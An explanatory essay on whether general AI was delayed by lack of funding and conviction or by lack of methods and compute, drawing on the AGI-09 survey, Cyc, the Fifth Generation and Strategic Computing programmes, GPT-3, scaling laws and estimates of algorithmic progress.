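In March 2009, Goertzel and two co-authors also surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers on general intelligence. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four were actively doing AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). Respondents estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, do science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpass people. They then considered how those dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

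AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for AI passing the Turing test of 2020 (10 per cent chance), 2040 (50 per cent) and 2075 (90 per cent). Assuming an extra $100 billion in funding moved respondents' predictions by only a few years, although a typing error in the questionnaire meant that some were considering $1 billion instead. Even $1 billion would have been a very large increase for a field in which Goertzel was looking for $5 million a year.

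Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Some expected a large influx of money to slow progress, because scholars would turn to administration and to getting rich, or because a wealthy field would suppress dissent. One thought that AGI would need a succession of tools, each built with the last, and that even a crash programme could not speed this up. The journal article on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that respondents were especially doubtful about funding concentrated on a few approaches.

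Goertzel and colleagues argue that the respondents' scepticism was probably sincere, since they stood to gain most from a larger budget. This is only partly convincing, because several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different ideas. That arrangement was the most likely to fund small teams like their own, whereas a single giant project would probably have chosen somebody else's design.

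Twenty-one people is a very small sample, and AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually optimistic about dates. At a 2006 meeting of mostly mainstream academics, by contrast, 41 per cent said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. But optimists who believe in their own designs should, if anything, expect too much from funding, so this bias does not explain why they expected so little from it.

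A greater weakness is that the answers depend on what respondents imagined the money would buy. Most favoured designs that combined several techniques, and no single technique had strong support. The questionnaire listed neural networks as a possible basis for AGI, but among respondents who favoured a single technique, the largest group chose probability theory. Few respondents can have imagined $100 billion a year being spent on larger neural networks.

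### Cyc

Nobody ran the experiment the survey described, but some 1980s projects had far more money than OpenCog. The sums below are approximate and not adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Length | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog, as Goertzel costed it in 2010 | 5 years | $25 million | $5 million |
| Cyc, from 1984 | about 40 years | $200 million | $5 million |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | 10 years | $300–400 million | $30–40 million |
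| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | 10 years | $1 billion | $100 million |

Cyc is the closest match to what Goertzel wanted, with the same yearly budget and a founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who aimed at general intelligence throughout. Lenat had first made his name with AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematics. Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that it is easy to generate true theorems mechanically but much harder to say which of them mathematicians will care about. Lenat gave AM about 250 rules of thumb for recognising a promising idea. Starting from set theory, AM reached the prime numbers, but once it had exhausted the rules it produced little of interest. He then wrote EURISKO, which could invent new rules of thumb, but it also stopped producing new ideas.

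Lenat concluded that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of common sense. A machine would need the same stock, so in 1984 he set out to write it down. The project, called Cyc, began inside a consortium of American technology companies formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the common sense Cyc needed, such as that a person must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

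Books seldom mention common-sense facts because every reader knows them, so Lenat's staff entered them into Cyc by hand, in a logical language. Any gap could lead to a strange conclusion. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The staff had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not the fact that a statue depends on its shape.

Lenat meant this work to be temporary, and compared it to priming a pump. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments. In 1985 he and his colleagues estimated that the first two stages would take 150 person-years. In 1990 he expected Cyc to be ready to learn for itself by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within another ten years.

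In 2016 Lenat said that Cyc was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes it choosing patients for clinical studies and looking for insider trading. It identified one suspicious case because an old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. Cyc had become a respectable commercial expert system, but it could not learn on its own, so the company still interviewed specialists and read through documents to prepare it for each new job.

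*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history of the project that puts its total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about twelve times the 165 person-years of labour in Goertzel's plan for OpenCog. The number of assertions grew thirtyfold after about 1990, but Cyc's ability to learn did not suddenly improve. The first of the tests borrowed from economics is whether progress jumps when an input increases. By that test, Cyc was short of something other than labour.

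Cyc lacked a way to turn ordinary English into its logic, so it could not read, though common sense was supposed to make reading possible. It also lacked a fast way to reason. Lenat wanted a language rich enough to express beliefs about other people's beliefs, but no program can derive everything that follows from statements in such a language, and even a partial search is slow. His engineers wrote more than a thousand modules for particular kinds of question. Cyc worked faster without its most general reasoning program, so they turned that program off in 2010.

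Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go, and that the rest went on what customers wanted. But even half of the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc is six times what Goertzel asked for.

Lenat had strong convictions, and they may have harmed him. For decades he dismissed neural networks as an attempt to get a "free lunch", meaning intelligence without the work of entering knowledge. Near the end of his life he hoped that large language models, which are neural networks, would translate English into logic for Cyc.

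### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than 50 billion yen on it over ten years. Much of the money went to a new institute in Tokyo, where engineers on loan from the country's electronics companies hoped to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and talk with users in ordinary language.

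Their method was logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine searches for a chain of rules that leads to an answer. For instance, given that Ann is Bob's mother, that Bob is Carol's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Ann is Carol's grandmother. The engineers expected many processors searching at once to make this fast enough for difficult problems.

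They built the parallel machines, which ran logic programs quickly but did not let users talk to a computer as they would to a person. Few customers wanted specialised hardware, because ordinary computers were improving fast and already ran the software businesses used. Gwern reports in *ARPA and SCI* that most Western assessments treat the project as a failure, or at least a poor investment. He also says that many of its goals were simply to get round the trouble computers had with Japanese text. If so, the project was a less direct attempt at general intelligence than its reputation suggests.

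The project may have had its greatest effect on American budgets. DARPA officials used the Japanese threat to persuade Congress to fund their own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. According to the summary of *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, the agency spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 to speed the arrival of "machines that think".

DARPA tried to advance hardware, software and applications at once. New chips would go into parallel computers, which would run AI software to support military systems. For those systems, *Computer technology*, a historical review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. Much of the $1 billion therefore went on hardware.

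The most ambitious piece of software was to be a generic expert system that engineers could adapt to any of these jobs. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 applications per second. Writing the 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had taken 20 person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years, so DARPA also needed a much quicker way to write them.

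The faster computers arrived, but the expert systems still did not scale. A simplified calculation shows why speed was not enough. If ten rules could apply at every step of an argument, a program searching ten steps ahead would have ten billion possible chains of rules to examine. Going from 100 rule applications per second to 12,000 makes the program 120 times as fast, but each further step multiplies the work by ten, so it can search only about two steps further in the same time. To do much better, the program needs information about which chains to ignore, and nobody knew how to provide that for problems in general.

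By 1987 DARPA was about to end its contracts with the two companies responsible for the generic system. The teams working on military applications wrote software for their own problems instead. Roland and Shiman judged the generic system "impossible at current levels of experience and understanding" (*Strategic Computing*, 2002, quoted by Gwern).

DARPA commissioned the history, gave the historians only part of the access to records that it had promised, and withdrew its money before they had finished. The people who had run the programme disagreed about what its goals had been. Gwern thinks the historians gave too much weight to personalities and office politics. In his view, the expert systems and robots failed because the technology did not work or needed more computing power than anyone had, and better managers would not have changed that. The contractors' trouble with expert systems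 supports his view, because Lenat had the same problem in a separate organisation.

DARPA did get useful results for its money. One program from the initiative planned logistics for the 1991 Gulf War and reportedly saved more than the whole initiative had cost. Researchers made progress in speech recognition with statistical methods. The robotic vehicles were slow and easily confused, but they eventually led to DARPA's races for driverless cars. These were successes in narrow AI, where researchers already had methods to spend the extra money on.

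### Weak computers or the wrong bet

Someone who blames a lack of effort can reply that these projects came too early, when computers were too weak for any amount of determination to be enough, and that a later project with the same determination might have succeeded.

Even a funder who had known in 1985 exactly which neural-network method would work could not have bought enough compute to use it. DARPA hoped for a computer that could do a billion calculations per second by 1992. Such a machine does about 3 × 10^16 calculations in a year. OpenAI needed roughly 3 × 10^23 to train GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, so the DARPA machine would have taken about ten million years. A thousand of them would still have taken ten thousand years.

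However, the reply gives little support to the claim that money was missing, because it makes a lack of compute the explanation, rather than a lack of will. It also doesn't hold for the method these projects chose. Computers became vastly faster over Cyc's roughly 40 years, but its general reasoning program was still too slow to be worth running.

The AGI-09 respondents instead preferred the explanation that the money had gone to too few ideas. Several cited the Fifth Generation project as a warning against following a single approach. Goertzel's dozen teams would have spread the risk. At $5 million each, they would have cost $60 million a year, less than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

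How much a dozen teams would help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of success and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

or 46 per cent. But suppose instead that all of them depend on the same missing thing, such as a faster computer, and that it has a 5 per cent chance of turning up. Then they succeed or fail together, and twelve teams have the same 5 per cent chance as one. For the 1980s the second case seems closer to the truth. By 2010 computers had improved so much that the first may have been more realistic, and that makes Goertzel's proposal more reasonable for the year in which he revised it than for the decades he was trying to explain.

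The three big projects were also less independent than they look. Japan's plans helped prompt both American projects, and people in all three expected intelligence to come from explicit rules and logical search. Their failures are therefore closer to one test of that idea than to three. They are strong evidence that money could not turn hand-written rules into general intelligence, but weak evidence about other methods.

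Strategic Computing offers some evidence in favour of small bets. The statistical approach to speech recognition was a minor part of the programme, but it lasted much better than the generic expert system at its centre. It uses recorded examples to estimate which sounds and words are likely to follow one another, so nobody has to write out all the rules of speech. But DARPA did fund this work, and its success did not show anyone at the time how to build a general intelligence.

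These cases rule out the simplest form of Goertzel's claim, because people with money and determination did try, and Lenat tried for most of his working life. But a wealthy backer in 2010 could have bought far more computing power than DARPA had in 1993, and the failures of the 1980s are weak evidence of what that backer would have achieved by using it for programs that learn from examples.

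## Large neural networks: a method few would pay to scale

OpenAI ran something close to that trial in 2020. It spent a few million dollars training a very large neural network, GPT-3, to predict text from the internet. The basic method was about two years old, and several richer companies could have paid to use it at the same scale but did not. This is the strongest historical evidence that AI was held back by lack of will rather than lack of know-how.

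### How a language model learns

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really came next more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

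In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes the order in which a language model learns. It first learns that some letters are more common than others, then which strings of letters are words, and then which words tend to appear together. Grammar comes later, and facts and reasoning later still. A model that expects ice cream to melt in a freezer makes a mistake that rarely affects its average score, so training corrects it only after the easier errors are gone. A small improvement in the average score can therefore reflect a large gain in understanding.

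On this argument, a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand about as much as a person. Gwern did not find this convincing before GPT-3. The model might have needed more text than exists, or might have kept memorising facts without learning to reason.

### The scaling law

Researchers measure a model's errors by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

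In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how loss changes with scale. They trained many models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls as a power of the compute used:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 calculations per second for a day.

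Using ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

These returns are poor but predictable. A developer can train a few small models cheaply, fit a line to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a model far too expensive to train. The network's design also mattered less than many people expected. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

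The formula describes a pattern in experiments, and the pattern could break. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data rather than universal theorems. The formula also predicts only the loss, and nobody knew how to tell from the loss what a model would be able to do.

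The scaling hypothesis is that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when given enough compute and data. This goes much further than the scaling law, but the law made the hypothesis easier to believe by showing no sign that bigger models would stop improving.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI tested the trend. GPT-2, its 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had almost the same design but 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. Training it on a cluster of chips that Microsoft provided took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. Gwern estimates that this compute cost about $5 million, not counting the research that led up to it.

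The loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a handful of examples. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and GPT-3 would often translate it without further training. Earlier models usually needed thousands of examples and separate training for each task.

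Sceptics had recently argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They pointed to LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, on which doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68 to 86 per cent when it was given examples of the task first.

GPT-3 was a long way from AGI, and it did badly on some tests of reasoning. OpenAI was close to the limit of what it would spend. A software bug had left some test questions in the training data, and Brown and colleagues wrote that retraining the model would have cost too much.

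### Why richer laboratories did not build it

Three years earlier, DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI estimated that training it took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, about half as much as GPT-3. So at least one rival had already used compute on this scale for a game.

Gwern argues that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had the chips, budgets and staff but did not believe in scale. In his account, Google Brain wanted results it could soon put into products. DeepMind aimed at AGI but expected to get there by reproducing the brain's abilities one at a time, each with its own algorithm. DeepMind was willing to pay to scale up a good algorithm once it had found one, but did not expect scale to make up for missing algorithms.

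OpenAI had less money, but it also had less to lose if a risky bet on scale failed, because it could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. It set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise the money from investors.

OpenAI's rivals were less passive than this account suggests. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. They could see that bigger models worked better, and they would probably have reached GPT-3's size step by step within a few years. If so, OpenAI's conviction brought GPT-3 forward by a few years at most, which is short compared with the history of AI but long enough to decide which company got there first.

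Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for conviction in a remark that Gwern quotes. He said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, and that the field still needed a lot of labelled data, a lot of compute and "conviction" that combining them would work. He was speaking of neural networks in general. Labelled data mattered for the image-recognition systems of 2012, which he helped to build, but GPT-3 did not need it. He also listed data and compute before conviction, so his remark does not support the view that only will was missing.

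### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when the available chips could train much more capable AI than anyone has built, because nobody has tried. Progress can then be sudden, since the first group to try does not have to wait for better chips.

In 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the size of the overhang. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, a total he rounded to $100 billion. The $5 million spent on GPT-3 was 0.005 per cent of that. Jones thought these companies could afford to spend $1 billion or more on a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute.

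They might not have needed to spend even that much. The $5 million estimate assumed roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but Jones calculated a minimum of about $25 from the price of ordinary graphics cards. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cost $3.6 billion at the higher price and $91 million at the lower one. He suspected other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching the lower figure. Getting hundreds of thousands of chips to work on one model is a hard engineering problem, so part of the apparent overhang was a shortage of know-how.

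Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times as large within months, but nine months later none had appeared. He called his warning "shrill" and concluded that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than he had thought.

His failed forecast is good evidence for the willingness explanation, because by then OpenAI had published both the method and the results, and the companies had the money but still held back. However, some of the apparent inaction was secrecy. DeepMind did not announce Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, until December 2021, well after starting work on it. Gwern had pointed out that 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters, but this does not show that nobody was building one.

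### Google's transformer and its unreleased chatbots

GPT-3 was a transformer, a kind of neural network Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before then, researchers usually used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) for text. An LSTM processes a passage one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, so details from early in the passage tend to get lost. A transformer can directly use any earlier token within its length limit. In training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

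Google therefore had the key invention, as well as more money and chips than OpenAI. In December 2025 its co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper and did not take it seriously enough, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He also said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things.

Brin was describing two failures of will. A company unwilling to build large models never learns how to make them work. One that builds them but will not release them does learn this, although it gives up revenue and what it could learn from millions of users. Google moved from the first failure towards the second. By the spring of 2022 it had a chatbot, LaMDA, and a 540-billion-parameter language model, PaLM, but the public could not use either.

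Unwillingness to build matters more than unwillingness to release in explaining what held AGI back. But unwillingness to release also has an effect, because it hides evidence that might persuade others to invest. The blogger dynomight argues that an impressive demonstration does more to spread a technology than its technical details do, because rivals who know what is possible will pay to work out the rest.

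In mid-2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reviewed the two years since GPT-3. Loss was still falling as predicted, and Facebook, DeepMind and Google had built large models of their own. Even so, Gwern thought most researchers remained uninterested in scaling or hostile to it. He predicted that over the next two years training runs costing $10 million would become routine, parameter counts would stop growing at about PaLM's size, and video would be the next medium for AI to master. He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

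He later called this last prediction his most important mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its popularity frightened the large companies into releasing their own chatbots. Google ordered its two AI laboratories to merge and build a competitor. This was the "AGI Sputnik" Goertzel had hoped for. Jones had expected a rush of investment within months of GPT-3, but it took two and a half years.

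Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. Greater willingness can explain why the companies' behaviour changed so quickly, since neither the method nor the supply of chips had changed much that month. However, the companies had also learned that ordinary people wanted to use such a system.

### Could it have happened in 2012 or 2015?

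If only conviction was missing, somebody with enough of it could have built GPT-3 much earlier. Gwern thinks this was possible, and writes that the world's computers and scientific budgets would have been enough "decades ago".

dynomight did the calculation for GPT-2, which took about 10^21 calculations to train. BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second by late 2005. It could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days. The table extends this to GPT-3 and to Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012, which reached 17.6 petaflop/s on a standard test.

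| Machine and type of network | Time to match GPT-2 | Time to match GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L (2005), transformer | 41 days | 36 years |
| Titan (2012), transformer | 16 hours | 7 months |
| Titan (2012), LSTM needing 7 times the compute | 5 days | 4 years |
| Titan (2012), LSTM needing 77 times the compute | 7 weeks | 44 years |

These times are too short because they assume that the machine runs at full speed and does nothing else. The rows for transformers also assume an invention that did not exist until 2017. A developer in 2012 would have had to use an LSTM, and estimates of the penalty differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the transformer's advantage at about seven times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at 77 times at 2017 compute levels, based on training small networks of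 both kinds. It also finds that the advantage grows with scale, so it may be larger still for GPT-3.

On these figures, somebody in 2012 could have matched GPT-2 with a few weeks' exclusive use of the world's fastest computer, but matching GPT-3 was impractical. Even the fastest machine of 2015, which was about twice as fast as Titan, would have needed 2 to 23 years to match GPT-3.

Thirty-six BlueGene/L supercomputers would have cost about $10 billion and could have trained GPT-3 in a year, but only if somebody had already invented the transformer. Governments spend that much on particle physics, but it is 2,000 times what OpenAI paid for GPT-3's compute, and in 2005 nobody could have told a government what it would get for the money.

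Extra compute might not have made up for the older kind of network's weaknesses anyway. Gwern thinks LSTMs and their relatives would probably have worked, because the transformer's main advantage is efficiency. But Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did and fell behind on later ones. GPT-3 learns a new task from examples earlier in the passage, so a giant LSTM might have lacked this ability.

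Data and software were lesser obstacles. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of web text collected between 2016 and 2019 and filtered it to 570 gigabytes. The web was already very large in 2012, though somebody would have had to collect and clean the text. Several training techniques that are now standard also did not exist in 2012, including Adam, a method for adjusting parameters published in 2014.

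Lack of will therefore seems to have become the only obstacle in about 2017, when the transformer appeared and DeepMind used half as much compute on Go as GPT-3 later used. It delayed GPT-3 by perhaps three years, but it cannot explain the decades before 2017 unless it also delayed the inventions themselves.

Norvig recalls that when he was a graduate student in about 1981, he and his friends built a neural network and gave it a real problem. It ran for about two days without finding a solution, so they went back to writing rules. Gwern estimates that a 2020 graphics chip would do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond. The students were willing to try neural networks, but gave up on them because their computer was too slow to show what the method could do.

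Faster computers existed, but Moravec wrote in 1998 that supercomputers went to more prestigious work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait until computing power became cheap. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two $500 gaming cards. Somebody with access to a supercomputer could plausibly have had a similar success years earlier, and researchers might then have invented something like the transformer sooner, but nobody can say how many years this would have saved.

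### Is conviction a form of will or of knowledge?

dynomight imagines that the ancient Romans, who had little reason to explore the Atlantic, find a chest of gold with a label that says it came from an island in the middle of the ocean. They would probably have learned to build better ships. The label contains nothing about shipbuilding, but it gives them a reason to learn it.

By this account, people in 2005 did not know that a large language model would be worth having. The American engineers who began working toward a Moon landing in 1961 already understood the physics and could plan how to get there. In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what it would cost or how good they could become, so refusing to spend billions on them looks like ordinary prudence.

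By 2020 this defence was weaker, because the price had fallen so far. For a company that valued success at $1 billion, a $5 million training run was worth paying for if its chance of success was above 0.5 per cent. Even a laboratory that thought the scaling hypothesis was probably wrong should therefore have tried it. The best reply is that a large company hears hundreds of proposals with a small chance of a huge payoff and cannot fund them all. But few of those proposals came with a graph of steady improvement as good as the one OpenAI published in January 2020.

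A lack of conviction therefore seems closer to a lack of knowledge when the evidence is private or does not exist yet, and closer to a lack of will when everyone can see the same evidence and only some act on it. In 2005 it was mostly a lack of knowledge. In 2020 OpenAI's rivals could read the same papers as OpenAI, so their lack of conviction was mostly a lack of will.

### Foresight or a lucky bet

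Lenat had as much conviction as anyone at OpenAI, but his method failed. If enough groups bet heavily on different methods, one may succeed by chance, and its founders will then look like visionaries.

OpenAI had a numerical prediction that it could check cheaply before spending more, which is a good reason to call its bet foresight. Each model it trained was a test of the trend, and a bend in the line would have been a reason to stop. Lenat had no such prediction. He expected Cyc to start learning for itself at some future size, and no smaller version could show whether he was right.

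The foresight had limits. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, and he had expected the gains to shrink before models reached 100 billion parameters. OpenAI could predict the loss, but it was partly lucky that a lower loss brought such useful abilities. Its formula also got the use of compute wrong: Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into larger models, with only a little more data. By 2022 researchers at DeepMind had found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which means that GPT-3 succeeded despite being too large for the amount of text it learned from.

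Sutskever himself no longer thinks AI's greatest need is more scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He too had an interest in this view, since by then he was running a start-up with much less compute than the largest developers.

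## How much of the pace of progress comes from spending and how much from better methods

Ideas and spending have both contributed to progress since 2012, although Sutskever's ages of research and scaling suggest that they alternate. Researchers have tried to measure how much each has added.

They usually start from effective compute, the amount of calculation that an older method would need to match a model's performance. A developer can raise it by spending more, by buying chips that do more calculations per dollar, or by finding methods that need fewer calculations for the same result:

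effective compute = money spent × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Because the factors multiply, the logarithms of their growth rates add up:

log(growth of effective compute) = log(growth of money) + log(growth of calculations per dollar) + log(growth of algorithmic efficiency)

According to the research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the cost of training the largest language models rises 3.5-fold a year, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together, these rates would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports.

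The dashboard has no rate for algorithmic efficiency. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

| | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 3.5× | 1.25 | 49% |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.49× | 0.40 | 16% |
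| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.48× | 0.91 | 35% |
| Effective compute | 12.9× | 2.56 | 100% |

On these figures, about half of the growth came from spending, which depends most directly on willingness. About a third came from AI researchers' know-how and about a sixth from chip-makers' know-how. These shares are approximate because the three rates cover different periods.

These shares measure how much each factor grew. They don't show which factor was scarce, because the identity is a form of the product model, in which doubling any factor has the same effect. The identity does imply that if budgets had stayed flat while the other two factors grew as they did, any given gain in effective compute would have taken roughly twice as long. This estimate assumes that researchers would have found the same methods on smaller budgets, which is doubtful.

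### Cotra's willingness to spend

Ajeya Cotra made willingness to spend an explicit variable in her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then asked when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much.

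Her answer depended on the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and what she called willingness to spend. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. For the United States, 1 per cent is now about $300 billion.

| | Cotra's assumption, growth per year | Measured growth per year |
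|---|---|---|
| Money for the largest training runs | 2.9× until 2025, then 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× to 1.4× | 2.5× (Ho and colleagues) |

The factor of 2.9 is the yearly growth needed to get from the $5 million of compute in GPT-3 to $1 billion five years later. Cotra was therefore close to the trend for the first five years, at a time when a billion-dollar training run sounded extravagant. Her larger error about spending was to expect growth to slow sharply after 2025. Epoch AI's figures show no such slowdown so far. On her path, the cost of a training run rises from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in about 2038. At 3.5-fold growth a year, that rise takes less than four years, though nobody can count on investors to sustain that growth.

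In her model, willingness to spend rises with time. The record since 2020 suggests that it also rises with evidence that the methods work, as it did after ChatGPT, so each improvement in methods can bring in more money. The rows of the table are therefore less independent than they look.

### How researchers measure better methods

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated it from the results of hundreds of language models. They worked out how much of the variation in performance was explained by scale, and credited the remaining improvement over time to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital. Ho and colleagues' estimate is also a residual, so it includes any improvement that scale doesn't explain, whether or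 not it came from better methods.

Newer models also tend to be larger, which probably distorts the estimate by making it hard to separate the effect of a later date from that of a bigger budget. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain by a factor of about ten.

To estimate the gains from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from a modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. The improvements included better ways to encode word order and adjust parameters. Most saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, but networks with all the improvements gained only 7.9 times, because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

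Adding other innovations from the literature still left the explained gain in small models below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain.

| Estimated gain, 2012 to 2023 | Growth per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5× | 35% |
| 2,200× (with Whitfill's correction) | 2.0× | 30% |
| 100× (upper limit for small models) | 1.5× | 20% |

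Most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

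The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. So the finding that one or two ideas account for most of the gain is less certain than the finding that most of the improvements that looked small really are small.

### Where money and know-how overlap

If a method pays off only at large scale, the value of knowing it depends on how much compute its owner can buy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute:

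capability = min(A, T) × T

| | Compute of 10 | Compute of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm quality of 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Algorithm quality of 1,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The better algorithm adds nothing when compute is 10, but it makes the system a hundred times as capable when compute is 1,000. We can't divide the rise in capability from 100 to 1,000,000 between spending and know-how, because most of it comes from having both.

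Real algorithms are less extreme, but the model helps explain why a good idea can seem less useful than it is when the computer running it is too small, as happened to Norvig and his friends. If researchers had invented something like the transformer in 2005, they would have seen a much smaller benefit than Google's researchers did in 2017.

Spending may also influence which methods developers find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large computers because they were buying large computers. If their budgets had been fixed, they might have looked for, and found, more methods that help small computers.

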